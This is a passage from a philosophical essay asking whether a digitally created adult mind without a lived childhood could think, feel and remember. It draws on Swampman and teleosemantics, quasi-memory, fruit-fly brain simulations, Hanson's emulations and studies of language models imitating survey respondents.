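On the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory, one cannot accept all this and still believe that Swampman sees colours and feels pain. McIntyre, in *Naturalizing Phenomenology*, writes that Dretske starts with a property that plainly physical systems can have and that shares some features of thought, then develops it until it amounts to mental representation. For Dretske, that property is having the function of indicating something. Skokowski, in *Review of Naturalizing the Mind*, gives the definition: $X$ represents a property $F$ if and only if $X$ has the function of indicating $F$.

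A car's speedometer illustrates two ways of having such a function. The needle moves with the car's speed even when the dial is blank, so it carries information about the speed. Once someone adds numbers, a driver can use that information. In Dretske's theory, evolution supplies something like the blank dial, and learning adds the numbers. Experience depends on functions the senses inherit, while beliefs depend on functions a person acquires by learning. A child who sees a tree for the first time has the same visual experience as an adult looking from the same angle, but only the adult believes it is a tree.

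Dretske holds that all mental facts are facts about representation, including facts about what it is like to see red. Facts about representation are facts about functions, and functions depend on history. So two brains in the same state can have different experiences if their histories differ. Swampman's eyes respond to red light exactly as Davidson's did, but they don't have the function of indicating red, so on this theory he has no experience of it.

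This counts against Ruth having experiences, but a childhood wouldn't help. The history that Dretske requires for experience is evolutionary, which is why the child can see the tree before learning anything about trees. A digital newborn that engineers designed from scratch and raised for twenty years would lack an evolutionary past just as Ruth does, and schooling couldn't provide one. Learning, and so a personal past, is essential only in Dretske's account of belief.

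### Replies to the objection

Many philosophers conclude that the theories are wrong. In *Teleosemantics and Swampman*, Ryder (2010) reports an informal survey of colleagues who share his general outlook. Swampman was the main thing keeping them from accepting teleosemantics. Teleosemantic theories explain what mental states are about by their functions, and explain those functions by a history of selection or learning. His colleagues reason that a theory must be false if it implies that Swampman, a perfect duplicate of a philosopher, has no thoughts.

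Papineau, in *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying About Swampman*, says the Swampman case is "not even the start of an objection" to teleosemantics. He regards the theory as a scientific reduction, which Ryder explains by comparison with the discovery that water is H₂O. Philosophers imagine a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up. Such a liquid wouldn't be water, so it wouldn't refute the chemistry. Similarly, if science finds that beliefs are states with a certain kind of history, then Swampman has states that resemble beliefs but aren't beliefs. On this view, our strong feeling that he believes things counts for no more than the feeling that the other liquid is water.

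Some defenders of teleosemantics also dismiss Swampman as fictitious and therefore irrelevant to a theory about real organisms. Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, argues that this doesn't save the theory. The dismissal would certainly stop working if somebody built Ruth, because she would be real and people would need to know whether the theory applied to her.

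Another weakness of the comparison with water is that it may settle what the word "belief" refers to without showing whether Ruth is missing anything important. Somebody dying of thirst could drink the other liquid, if it works in the body as water does, without caring what chemists call it. Millikan thinks that anyone who enters the debate has to show that it isn't merely about words. Her own answer is that the science of human psychology covers creatures related by descent, so it doesn't apply to Swampman. That gives psychologists a reason to be careful with the word "human", but it is less clearly a reason to conclude that Ruth isn't thinking.

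Dretske tried to make his verdict easier to believe by comparing Swampman to a car. He imagined a whirlwind assembling a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of his Toyota Tercel. The needle on the duplicate's fuel gauge goes down as the tank empties, but Dretske expected people to agree that it doesn't represent the fuel level, because nothing gave it that function. He then invited them to say the same about Swampman. But nobody thinks an ordinary fuel gauge has thoughts or feelings either, so intuitions about the car may not carry over to a creature that cries out when it burns its hand.

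Ryder accepts the comparison with water but gives Swampman more than Papineau's argument does. He believes that the cortex builds models of regularities in the world, and he compares it to a machine that makes a mould of a hat and uses it to produce a small plastic copy. The copy represents that hat because the hat was its template. If the machine breaks down and produces a blob that happens to look like Elvis, the blob doesn't represent Elvis. Swampman's brain contains many structures like the blob. They match Davidson's house, friends and mother, but none of those things shaped them.

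Swampman can still use these structures, much as a hiker who finds a rock shaped like Davidson's house could use it to work out where the rooms are. The structures also interact with his senses and movements as beliefs and desires do. So Ryder thinks Swampman has beliefs and desires, and that we can explain why he opened a door by saying he wanted to see his mother and expected to find her inside. But this content is only a practical convenience. When the real Davidson mistakes an elm for a beech, his belief is false because beeches shaped the structure he is using. If Swampman uses a structure that fits elms and beeches equally well, there is no fact about which tree he has in mind, and so no fact about whether he is wrong.

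In Ruth's case, this view is less alarming than denying outright that she thinks, but it depends on a theory of the cortex that may be false, as Ryder recognises. It also leaves the present-state argument mostly intact, because on this view her present state is enough for her to have beliefs and desires, while her history determines what they are about.

Davidson said he wasn't claiming that an accidental or artificial creature could never think, and that Swampman only needs time to build up a causal history with the things around it. Ruth would begin to do this at breakfast, when she picks up a cup. Her brother comes round at noon, and by evening he and the cup have both repeatedly caused the states in her that seem to be about them. Davidson didn't say how long this takes, but it should take Ruth less time than an infant, since she can already tell cups and people apart.

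Some of Ruth's thoughts would take longer to connect to anything, or never would. Millikan points out that many people will never again learn anything about molybdenum or use what they know about it. If Ruth has a "molybdenum" thought like theirs, living longer won't connect it to molybdenum. Her thoughts about the maths teacher have even less chance of connecting to anything, because there is no teacher for her to meet. But if Davidson is right, she needs some dealings with the world, and she can have those as an adult.

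Living longer wouldn't be enough for Millikan or Dretske, because it doesn't give anyone an evolutionary past. Some philosophers in their tradition think that when a brain strengthens some connections and prunes others during its lifetime, this is also a kind of selection, which can give the remaining connections a function. On that view, Ruth's brain could start acquiring functions as soon as it began to learn.

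### How much past does consciousness need?

The present-state argument assumes that a mind has its state at an instant. In *Physicalism, consciousness and history*, Pruss (2024) argues that physicalists, who think consciousness is entirely physical, should reject this assumption. He says that if history plays no part, a conscious state must consist of what different parts of a brain are doing at the same time. But according to relativity, observers moving relative to one another disagree about which events in different places happen at the same time, whereas they can't sensibly disagree about whether someone is conscious.

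Pruss's example is Alice, who exists for a single instant and is conscious in it. For one observer, all of her exists at once. For an observer moving relative to the first, different parts of her exist at different times, and at any one time there is only a two-dimensional slice of her, which is too thin to be conscious. Alice would therefore be conscious for one observer and not for the other, which Pruss considers absurd. He concludes that if physicalism is true, the past is part of what makes up a conscious state. He is tempted to add that the past is not part of it, and that physicalism is therefore false, but he isn't very confident about that.

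Pruss notes that some physicalists already require a history, either of earlier life or of thousands of years of evolution. His own argument doesn't need anything like that much. Take two events at opposite sides of a brain, a distance $L$ apart, that are simultaneous from the brain's own point of view. An observer moving past at speed $v$ along the line between them finds that they are separated by

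$$\Delta t = \frac{vL/c^2}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. For a brain 15 centimetres across and an observer at half the speed of light, this is about 0.3 billionths of a second. A single nerve impulse lasts roughly a thousandth of a second, which is more than three million times as long.

The gap grows without limit as the observer approaches the speed of light, so adding a few billionths of a second to Alice's life won't remove the problem for everybody. A better repair is to identify a conscious state with a process that takes, say, a tenth of a second. Observers still disagree about which events in the process are simultaneous, but they agree about which events belong to it and which of them caused which. (A physicalist could also say that only the brain's own point of view matters, in which case even an instant might do.)

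So Pruss gives a reason to replace "state" in the argument with "short stretch of activity". Ruth's makers load $x(0)$, and the computer calculates the next few thousand states from it. After a tenth of a second of subjective time, she has a real past of that length. If consciousness needs a past like that, she has one before she finds the coffee cups.

### An accident, a copy and a design

Nothing about Swampman comes from the things he seems to think about, and his resemblance to Davidson is a coincidence. A digital mind that worked would almost certainly have an origin that explained why it worked, and this affects what the critics can say about it.

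Suppose Ruth's makers had scanned a woman who had really failed an exam. The exam changed her brain, the scanner recorded the change, and the makers loaded the record, so a causal chain connects a real exam to the digital memory. Ryder mentions that photographs need templates too, and a print made from another print still shows the person in the original. The digital copy would remember an exam that somebody else took, which philosophers call a quasi-memory, but the memory would be about a real event.

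Millikan might object that a scanned copy of a person isn't human, since on her account dogs have to be born of other dogs. But she also thinks that members of a species form a real kind because new genes are copies of old ones, and she describes a person tomorrow as a sort of copy of the same person today. A scanned mind also resembles its original because of copying. Swampman's resemblance to a person doesn't come from copying, so her arguments against him don't straightforwardly apply to a scanned mind.

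A designed mind is harder to judge. The engineers who decide what goes into Ruth's file have drunk from cups and looked up Paris on a map, so cups and Paris have had some influence on her. Millikan allows that people can form a concept of a thing by dealing with others who have dealt with it, and Ruth's relation to her makers may be close enough to that. Dretske's theory is less favourable to Ruth, because it separates natural functions from conventional ones. A speedometer indicates speed only because people gave it that function. If Ruth's makers gave her eyes their function in the same way, her eyes might represent red only in the way a speedometer represents speed.

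The table lists the verdicts. The verdicts on copied and designed minds are less certain because they extend what these philosophers wrote about other cases.

| Account | Formed by accident | Copied from a person | Designed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present state is enough | Thinks and feels | Thinks and feels | Thinks and feels |
| Davidson | No thoughts until it has dealt with the world | Probably thinks, through the original's contact with things | Doubtful at first; thinks later |
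| Millikan | No thoughts | Probably thinks, if copying passes on both histories | Unclear |
| Dretske | No thoughts or experience | Thinks and feels only if copying passes on natural functions | Neither, if its functions come only from its makers |
| Ryder | Beliefs and desires that aren't true or false | Ordinary beliefs and desires | Ordinary ones where real things served as templates |

Under these theories, a copied adult that started this morning has a stronger claim to a mind than one that formed by accident and has been walking around for a year. The theories require something that connects the mind's states to the world and gives its parts their functions. People usually get the connection to the world through childhood, but another person's childhood may already have provided it for the copy.

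### Adult fruit flies that skipped being larvae

This view assumes that someone can say what the "right state" includes. In *Everything and More*, Mandelbaum asks whether a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which, would be enough to reproduce a mind. He points out that the task becomes much less clear if the chemistry of the cells also matters. He also finds it more plausible to define a belief by what it does than to define the experience of green that way. A copy with the right wiring might then match a person's beliefs without matching their experience.

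Researchers have started to test how much a simulation can reproduce from the wiring of a fruit fly's brain alone. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu et al., 2024) describes a simulation with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synaptic connections, based on a map of an adult female fly's brain. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses charge and fires when the total crosses a threshold. The number of synapses between two neurons sets the strength of their connection, and the chemical that the sending neuron probably releases determines whether it excites or inhibits the other. The researchers did not simulate a larva first or train the model to behave like a fly.

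When Shiu and colleagues activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the motor neurons that extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. The model also predicted which other neurons would set off this movement, and the team tested these predictions by using light to switch on neurons in living flies. The model made useful predictions about how different tastes interact, and about the circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae after something touches them. With an adult wiring diagram and a simple rule for neurons, it could predict a good deal about these behaviours.

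The model leaves out a great deal. Its neurons have no shape and are silent until something stimulates them. It has no direct electrical connections between cells, no slower chemical signals such as neuropeptides, and no hunger to make sugar more attractive at some times than others. It also has no body, so a "feeding movement" is only activity in a motor neuron.

Later work has mainly made fly brain models faster and given them a body. In 2025 Felix Wang and colleagues put the fly's network of about 140,000 neurons on twelve of Intel's Loihi 2 chips, whose design imitates networks of neurons, and ran it much faster than on a conventional computer. In 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a brain model based on Shiu's to a simulated fly body, which walked, groomed itself and fed. Signals from a small set of the brain's output neurons steered the body, but separate control software worked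 out how to move the legs. Mandelbaum expected that giving a copied brain a body and surroundings would be a small problem compared with copying the brain. The simulated fly is modest evidence that he was right, although it needed the extra software to walk.

These are the nearest actual cases to a mind that starts as an adult, but we can't yet learn anything from them about personal memory. Practically every fruit fly feeds and grooms, so reproducing these behaviours is a step towards a template of a general fly rather than a copy of a particular one. Flies do form memories, such as learning to avoid a smell that comes with an electric shock, largely because certain synapses change in strength. Shiu's model treats every synapse as equally strong, so it wouldn't capture a change in strength that left the number of synapses the same. Its connections also stay fixed while it runs, so it can't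 learn anything new.

Researchers also don't know what the mapped fly had learned, so they have no specific memory to test for in the model. They could train a fly to avoid a particular smell, map its brain and see whether the resulting model avoids that smell too, but none of these three projects tried this.

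## The view that a past lived by others can stand in for a childhood

If a simulated fly avoided a smell that the mapped fly had learned to avoid, it would do so because another fly had received an electric shock. On the third view about Ruth, somebody likewise has to live through the experiences that make an adult, but it can be somebody other than that adult.

People who hold this view agree with Ana, in Chiang's story, that skill and common sense have to come from a life. They also agree with the second view that makers can load the results into a mind that never lived that life. They disagree with the second view about cases where nobody lived the life. Suppose a random process happened to produce a Ruth exactly like some real woman. On the second view, this Ruth has everything she needs for a mind. Someone who holds the third view can reply that she still lacks something, which makes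 the demand for a lived past constitutive, or that no maker could count on such luck, which makes the demand practical. The constitutive reply works best for memory.

### Remembering what someone else lived through

People normally say that you can remember only what happened to you. Shoemaker (1970), in *Persons and Their Pasts*, proposed a looser relation called quasi-memory, which requires only that someone or other was aware of the event. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, gives the usual definition. I have an accurate quasi-memory of an experience if:

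- I seem to remember having it,
- someone did have it, and
- my apparent memory depends causally on that experience, in the right kind of way.

Ordinary memories meet all three conditions, so they are quasi-memories of one's own experiences.

In Parfit's example, Jane has never been to Italy but agrees to have some of Paul's memory traces copied into her brain. She wakes up seeming to remember a flash of lightning in Venice that forked and struck both a bell tower and the funnel of a passing tugboat. Paul remembers the lightning too, and has kept the newspaper that reported it. Parfit concludes that Jane knows, from the inside, part of what it was like to be Paul that day, including how the flash looked to him.

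A Ruth copied from a woman who failed an exam would be in Jane's position, except that nobody has told her that her memories are someone else's. On Parfit's account, Jane's new memories give her knowledge of Paul's life only if she knows roughly where they came from. Ruth has an accurate picture of a real exam but is wrong about who sat it. She is also wrong about where it happened, because the building she takes for her old school is a simulated one where nobody ever sat an exam. Shoemaker describes a mistake of this kind, in which a man remembers an explosion accurately but places it in front of the wrong one of two identical buildings.

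Shoemaker also found that very little would be left of quasi-memory without the causal condition, if it only had to match something that somebody once experienced. Someone might quasi-remember a stone rolling from the top of a hill to the middle, and then from the middle to the bottom. If the two halves match the experiences of two different people, there may have been two hills and two stones, and perhaps no stone ever rolled all the way down. With a causal link, an investigator could in principle trace the memory back to the event. The randomly produced Ruth has no such link, so her memory might match a real girl's exam in every detail and still give her no knowledge of that girl.

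Skills are different, because Ruth can climb stairs whether or not her ability comes from anyone's past experience of climbing them. So the constitutive version of the third view is plausible for knowledge of the past but rather weak for everything else.

A quasi-memory must come from the original experience "in the right kind of way", so it also matters how a maker produces it. Shoemaker mentions someone who tells a friend about an event, forgets it completely, and later hears about it from the friend. The original experience is a cause of the new knowledge, but the person doesn't remember the event. A maker who writes a memory for Ruth from a woman's diary seems to be doing something similar, since the only link to the woman's exam is a written description. By this standard, copying the trace gives Ruth a quasi-memory, while working from the diary gives her something closer to hearsay that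 feels like memory.

### Whose past it was

You can seem to remember shouting in a meeting when nobody shouted. But if you accurately remember the shouting from the inside, you normally can't be wrong that it was you who shouted. Shoemaker points out that with quasi-memory, you can be. In *A defence of quasi-memory*, Roache (2006) says that from a quasi-memory of doing something, I can infer that somebody did it, but whether that person was me is a further question. Parfit (1971), in *Personal Identity*, thought that people who knew they could have such memories would come to experience them differently, thinking "Someone, probably I, did that" instead of "I did that".

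Ruth might be the same person as the woman who was scanned. Parfit distinguishes being exactly alike from being the same person. In his story, a machine on Mars builds a Replica of him while he is still alive on Earth, and pinching one of them doesn't hurt the other. A million Ruths can't all be the woman, because no two of them are the same person. A single Ruth is harder to judge. Shoemaker thinks that an unbranched chain of the right causal links is enough for personal identity. If scanning supplied such links and destroyed the original, then on his view Ruth would be the woman who failed the exam. She would therefore have had a childhood, and even someone who thinks a mind has to be raised could accept her.

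The philosopher Marya Schechtman makes a more basic objection to borrowed memories, arguing that the "mineness" of a memory can't be separated from its content. If Jane has someone else's memory of Venice and seems to remember being there herself, she is deluded. Schechtman argues that a memory that avoids this delusion has to presuppose that Jane is the person who was there.

Klein and Nichols (2012), in *Memory and the Sense of Personal Identity*, describe the case of R.B., a 43-year-old engineer who was hit by a car while cycling. Afterwards he could recall scenes from his past at will, and other people confirmed that the events had happened, but the memories didn't feel like his. He said that remembering a childhood trip to the beach felt "as if I was looking at a photo of someone else's vacation." He had no such trouble with memories formed after the accident. The feeling of ownership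 returned to his old memories one at a time, in no order he could make out, until after perhaps eight months he seemed to own them all. Klein and Nichols conclude that one part of the memory system retrieves a scene and another marks it as one's own.

R.B. is one patient describing his own experience, and most people would say that he really was the boy on the beach. His case shows that the feeling of ownership can come apart from an accurate scene. It doesn't show that a scene can move from one brain to another. Still, it suggests that Ruth's makers have a choice. They could copy the exam together with the feeling that it happened to her, or leave the feeling out, so that she had the scene and took it, correctly, for somebody else's. R.B. lived with a past like that for months, knew who he was throughout, and could plan ahead. (He even found it a help. Learning to walk again didn't depress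 him, because it didn't feel as though he was the one who used to walk.)

Schechtman has since made a related claim, that a memory's meaning depends partly on the rest of the mind around it, so some of that meaning is lost in a very different mind. *Further thoughts on memory* replies that cases of amnesia and multiple personality make this doubtful, and that people in Parfit's imagined cases of a person dividing in two could still quasi-remember another's experiences. The reply is convincing for exact copies, which keep the whole surrounding mind. It is less convincing for Jane, who gets a few of Paul's memory traces but none of his habits or friendships. Memories might also lose some of their meaning if makers change the copied mind.

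### One childhood, a million adults

A maker who copies a raised mind pays for the raising once. If $N$ adults come from one childhood of length $T$, then

$$\text{childhood per adult} = \frac{T}{N}$$

Twenty subjective years are about 10.5 million minutes, or ten and a half minutes for each of a million copies. (This is each adult's share of a childhood that one person lived in full, whereas the ten and a half minutes at a million times normal speed were clock time.) The share would stay small even with many failed attempts. If a maker had to raise 150 children to get one who turned out well, it would be about 26 hours per adult.

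The misery gets shared out in the same odd way. One girl repeats a year of maths, and a million women remember it.

Those women would all have the same teacher, the same brother and the same opinion of themselves. For more variety, a maker could raise a thousand children and copy each of them a thousand times. That would average 7.3 days of childhood per adult, still only a thousandth of a human upbringing.

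Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* describes an economy based on this saving. An "em" is a whole brain emulation, and Hanson expects employers to train one for a job and copy it a million times. In a passage that Econlib quotes, he argues that the most skilled ems would be as plentiful as any other kind. Employers now hire fewer lawyers than janitors because lawyers are expensive, but in this economy they would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors. Wages would still reflect the cost of training for particular tasks, but would vary much less with other differences between workers.

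Copying also changes which losses matter. Hanson, quoted in Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, thinks that erasing every copy of a trained em might be a great loss, while erasing one copy made a few hours ago would usually be a small one. The reviewer is uneasy about this, with reason, since the copy might not agree with its employer that the loss is small. But Hanson is right about what it takes to replace an upbringing, because nobody has to raise the child again as long as one copy survives.

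Hanson says little in his book about whether anyone in such an economy would raise children. He expects ems to become less able to learn new skills as they gain experience, so employers would keep needing fresh minds. Employers could get these by restarting a copy saved at twenty, though if it was saved long ago, its knowledge of the world would be out of date.

A better reason to raise some children as emulations is that they would probably adapt to that life better than people scanned as adults, and so be more productive. Someone scanned at forty grew up with one body and one speed of thought, and never met a copy of herself. A child who grew up among copies might find it ordinary to meet her own, and to change bodies or speeds. If so, emulated children would matter more as the society matured, even if the first emulations were all adults.

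Creating such a child would be difficult. Scanning a living child by a method that destroys the brain would count as killing in most countries. Growing one inside the computer from a simulated embryo avoids that, but requires modelling many more kinds of cell than an adult brain contains, and small errors in simulating cell division could build up. The maker would also have to wait years of subjective time for a working adult.

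The argument from adaptation doesn't require every em to have its own childhood, however, because one person who grew up as an em could pass on the advantage to every copy. The argument also has little bearing on Ruth, who lives in an ordinary simulated town. A childhood in an ordinary physical town would prepare her for it quite well.

### How far a maker can change the details

A million identical women would make a poor town, so the makers have to use the raised mind as a template and change parts of it to get different people.

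Replacing a person's whole psychology with someone else's is the simplest case to imagine, though not to carry out. Dainton gives the example of a person who wakes up with Napoleon's psychology. He classes this as a partial simulation because only the inner part of experience is artificial, while the bedroom is real and the person perceives it normally. This person's psychology would be coherent, since all of it comes from one life, but it would clash with his surroundings. He would speak French to the people around him, and his habits of movement would suit a different body.

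Dainton also imagines someone lying on a couch while implants give them the experience of flying a plane and false memories of being an experienced pilot. Those memories wouldn't have to come with the skill. The person could remember many landings and still be unable to land a plane, just as someone can remember their driving lessons and still fail the test.

Changing a mind piece by piece creates conflicts within it. Parfit describes a surgeon with a long row of switches. The first few delete a few memories, add a few of Napoleon's and make the patient more bad-tempered. If the surgeon flips them all, the patient's psychology is wholly Napoleon's. Parfit uses this case to argue that somewhere in the middle the question "Will that person be me?" has no answer. He can assume that every setting produces a working person, but someone making a digital mind this way would have to check. The person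 in the middle might remember both reviewing the Imperial Guard and learning to drive, and would have to make sense of having both memories.

In his 1971 paper, Parfit considers how two people might fuse into one. Their compatible features would coexist. If one loves Palladio and plans to visit Venice, and the other loves Giotto and plans to visit Padua, the resulting person would have both tastes and both plans. Incompatible features would weaken or cancel, so a Labour voter who hates red hair and a Conservative who loves it would become a floating voter who is indifferent to it. The resulting person could keep all the quasi-memories.

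That last detail is a problem because the reasons for votes don't average out the way the votes themselves may. The floating voter still remembers why one of her predecessors voted Labour and why the other didn't, and presumably finds both sets of reasons vivid.

A rough calculation suggests how quickly clashes pile up when a maker changes details independently. With $n$ changed details there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. If any pair clashes with probability $p$, and the pairs are independent, the chance of no clash at all is

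$$(1-p)^{n(n-1)/2}$$

A hundred details form 4,950 pairs. Even if only one pair in a thousand clashes, the maker should expect about five contradictions, and the chance of none is 0.7 percent. These numbers are invented, and five contradictions wouldn't do serious harm, since most people probably have more. But the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of details, so a check that is easy for ten details is a different kind of task for ten thousand.

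Some changes reach further than others. The makers could change the colour of the maths teacher's coat without touching anything else. Renaming the brother is harder, because Ruth has heard his name called up the stairs in a hundred memories. Turning the failed exam into a triumph means altering her arithmetic, the tension she feels in shops, her idea of what she is like, and perhaps her sympathy for people who struggle at school. At some point, starting from a woman who passed would be less work than continuing to edit Ruth's past.

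### Language models with a life history

The closest existing thing to a template with added details is a language model told to imitate a particular person. The model supplies grammar and general knowledge learned from other people's writing, and a text about the person supplies the rest. Whether or not these systems are sentient, they give evidence about how much of a person's behaviour such a text can reproduce.

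An early version came from *Generative Agents* (2023), in which Joon Sung Park and others filled a small virtual town, Smallville, with characters run by a language model. Each character had a growing record of its experiences and could reflect on them and make plans. The researchers interviewed the characters about their plans and about sudden events, such as a burning breakfast. Then 100 people compared how believable the answers were from four versions of the system and from a human writer. The study couldn't test whether the answers were accurate about a real person, because the characters weren't based on real people.

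The next project compared simulations with real people. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer spent about two hours with each of them, asking about their lives from childhood on and their views on society. The participants then filled in surveys, played games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated the surveys and games, which showed how consistent their own answers were. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) reports that on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, simulations based on the interviews were 85 percent as accurate as the participants' own second answers.

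That figure sounds better than it is. In a later version of the study, which used the model Claude Opus 5.5, a program that gave everybody the most common answer would have been right 59.3 percent of the time. The participants matched their own earlier answers 79.5 percent of the time. Measured as a proportion of that, the program that treats everyone alike would score 75 percent. It is more informative to ask how far a simulation gets from the common answer towards the person's own consistency:

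$$\text{share of the distance} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 59.3}{79.5 - 59.3}$$

The table applies this formula to the accuracy figures that Park and colleagues give.

| What the model received about the person | Answers right | Share of the distance |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, race and similar facts | 60.4% | 5% |
| A short self-description | 59.7% | 2% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 50% |
| The two-hour interview | 69.4% | 50% |
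| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 67% |

A paragraph that people wrote about themselves was almost no help, while an interview of about 6,500 words closed half the gap. Even a random fifth of the interview gave 67.1 percent. Bullet-point summaries did nearly as well as the full transcripts, so the help came mostly from the facts rather than the person's way of talking. The interview contained the answer to about one question in ten. For roughly another four in ten, it gave the model something to reason from. For example, someone who mentions being enrolled in school probably has no supervisor at work.

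Park and colleagues also trained a smaller model on other participants' answers to the same questions. Given a person's interview and surveys, the model scored 69.0 percent before this training. A version trained with that material scored 75.2 percent, and one trained with only demographic facts scored 62.2 percent. This roughly fits the third view, since training on other people's answers improved the template but the model still needed a good deal of material from the individual.

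One of the simulations' mistakes was stereotyping. A simulation given only a person's demographic facts agreed with that person 61 percent of the time, but it agreed 75 percent of the time with a generic simulation given no information about the person. Adding the interview and surveys raised agreement with the person to 73 percent and lowered agreement with the generic simulation to 64 percent. Simulations given a short self-description still leaned strongly towards the demographic stereotype.

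The simulated people were too consistent in their opinions, and they differed too little from one another. The average strength of correlation between pairs of survey answers, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.12 for real people, 0.36 for demographic simulations and 0.21 for simulations with full backgrounds. A maker who carefully removed every contradiction from Ruth would add to this excess consistency.

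The simulations did worst on the games, in which participants decided, for instance, how much money to share with a stranger. With the fullest backgrounds, the simulations' predictions were off by an average of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Guessing the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and people's own repeat choices differed from their first by 0.21. The simulations chose too much like someone trying to maximise earnings, and life stories did not correct this. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may show what people say they value without showing how they act when money and reputation are involved. The same problem could affect any attempt to write Ruth's values from a description of them.

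Newer work shows how much easier it is to imitate a population than a person. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that runs on a laptop and uses no interviews or individual training records. It predicts how groups divide over a question, and its error is the total variation distance, which compares the simulated share $p_i$ who give each answer with the real share $q_i$:

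$$\mathrm{TVD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

On opinion surveys, the average error was 0.061, meaning that about six people in a hundred would have to change their answers for the two sets of answers to match. The system also got the direction of differences between groups right 84.3 percent of the time. On new questions, its error was 0.047, compared with 0.033 for Claude Opus 5.5. A maker could use this method to create a plausible population of voters without accurately reproducing any real individual.

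All of these tests are short, but Ruth has to stay Ruth for years, and the little evidence on that is old. *Simulating Public Administration Crisis* (2023) lists degrading memory among the limits of its simulated citizens, along with the risk that their behaviour becomes uniform in long runs. Models have improved enormously since then and now complete long tasks well, but they could do that without keeping one person's character throughout.

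### What a template supplies well and badly

A template is best at supplying the knowledge and skills that nearly everyone in a culture has. Grammar, table manners and the knowledge that cups break are common to so many lives that it hardly matters whose lives they came from. The same is true of walking, as long as the new body resembles the old one.

A past lived by others can supply opinions and broad traits fairly well if the maker has enough detail to add. In the interview study, the simulations' scores for five personality traits correlated at 0.86 with people's own scores, compared with 0.95 between people's own scores when they took the test twice. The language models needed only a few thousand words about each person to do this, which suggests that much of what makes someone's opinions distinctive can be described briefly. How people act on their values is harder to supply, at least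 from what they say about themselves.

Memories of particular events fit this view worst. A template contains either no exam or somebody else's. If the makers copy another woman's trace whole, Ruth gets a quasi-memory of a real exam, with that woman's classroom and teacher in it. The more they rewrite the trace to suit Ruth's town, the less it is a memory of anything. Shoemaker compares quasi-memories from another person to small tributaries joining a river, and says that a tributary which supplied more of them than one's own past would be the main stream. If Ruth were made from a hundred women, each supplying one percent of her past, no one woman's past would be the main stream.

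Attachments raise the same problem, because Ruth loves her brother in particular, and an exact copy of her would have that love without having the brother. The makers could copy him too. If the two siblings had grown up together, their copies would quasi-remember the same kitchen and the same quarrels, and each would be right about what the other is like. The makers could likewise raise a town of a thousand people once and copy the whole town a thousand times, still at 7.3 days of childhood per adult. It is harder to say whether the new Ruth would love the copied brother or only the original, since she would never have met either man before.

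## What growing up does to a brain

Copying a town of adults works only if a brain can function without having grown up itself. Nobody can test that directly yet, but psychologists and neuroscientists know much about what happens when a brain misses part of its normal development. In her part of *The sounds of science* (Alexander, Allen and colleagues, 2019), the psychologist Gerianne Alexander used that knowledge to predict how a human adult assembled molecule by molecule, with no past, would behave.

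### An adult assembled without a past

Infants learn the sound patterns of their language by tracking which sounds tend to follow which, and by twelve months they can no longer tell apart sounds that only other languages use. They learn words next, and then sentences. Children who grow up without language do badly when they are finally exposed to it, so Alexander predicts that the constructed adult would have a limited capacity for speech.

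The adult would do better at reading emotions. People blind from birth make the usual faces of anger, fear and sadness, which suggests that those expressions don't have to be learned by watching. Gestures, however, do have to be learned that way. A thumb and finger joined in a ring can mean "all is well" in one culture and be obscene in another, and the adult would have no way of knowing which meaning applied.

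Alexander expects more serious trouble with attachment. According to the theory she relies on, children's early bonds with caregivers give them a model of themselves in relation to other people, which they need as adults for friendship and love. Playmates later teach them the rules of courtship. The constructed adult might want friends and a partner but would miss the signals that invite or discourage an approach. It would also have a weak sense of self, because people learn what they are like partly by comparing themselves with others in their group. Biology might help a little, since young monkeys show some of the same preferences for trucks or dolls as boys and girls do.

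A constructed adult could learn, as London cab drivers do when they memorise the city's streets. But Alexander points out that training in social skills has had only limited success with autistic people. If the constructed adult caught up easily, she says, biology would contribute far more to social competence than scientists now believe.

She leaves open why the critical period for language ends. A critical period is a stretch of development in which experience has an unusually strong and lasting effect. If the one for language ends at a certain age, an adult brain has missed it. If it ends because earlier experience has shaped the brain, an adult brain without any experience might still be able to learn a language as an infant does.

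### How experience shapes the wiring

At birth the main long-distance cables of the human brain are in place but immature. About half of the adult's synapses, the connections between neurons, form after birth, over roughly 25 years, according to *Is artificial consciousness achievable?* (Farisco, Evers and Changeux, 2024). The paper describes this growth as repeated waves of overproduction and selection, in which neurons form more connections than the brain will keep, activity strengthens some of them, and the rest disappear. Changeux and two colleagues set out this theory mathematically in 1973. The removal of unused connections peaks in late childhood and adolescence, according to *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues, 2024).

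In the classic experiments, researchers kept one of a kitten's eyes shut during its first months. Neurons in the visual cortex that would normally respond to that eye came to respond to the other one, and the deprived eye saw poorly after it was opened. Shutting an adult cat's eye for as long had very little effect.

The critical period ends partly because inhibitory neurons mature and nets of protein and sugar form around some of them. When Tommaso Pizzorusso and colleagues dissolved these nets in the visual cortex of adult rats in 2002, shutting one eye could again change how the cortex responded. Experience also affects the timing. Animals raised in the dark keep their critical period for longer, as Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) note in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*. For vision, the answer to Alexander's question seems to be that both age and experience matter.

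This is already good news for a digital mind. Ruth's makers could make her brain's connections as easy or hard to change as they liked, because how easily they change is part of the rule $f$ that carries her brain from one state to the next.

### Children who missed part of it

The closest human case for language is deafness. Most deaf children have hearing parents, and some encounter no language they can fully perceive until they reach a school where people sign. People tend to master a first language less well the later they encounter it, according to *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?* (2025), which gives deaf learners of American Sign Language as the standard example.

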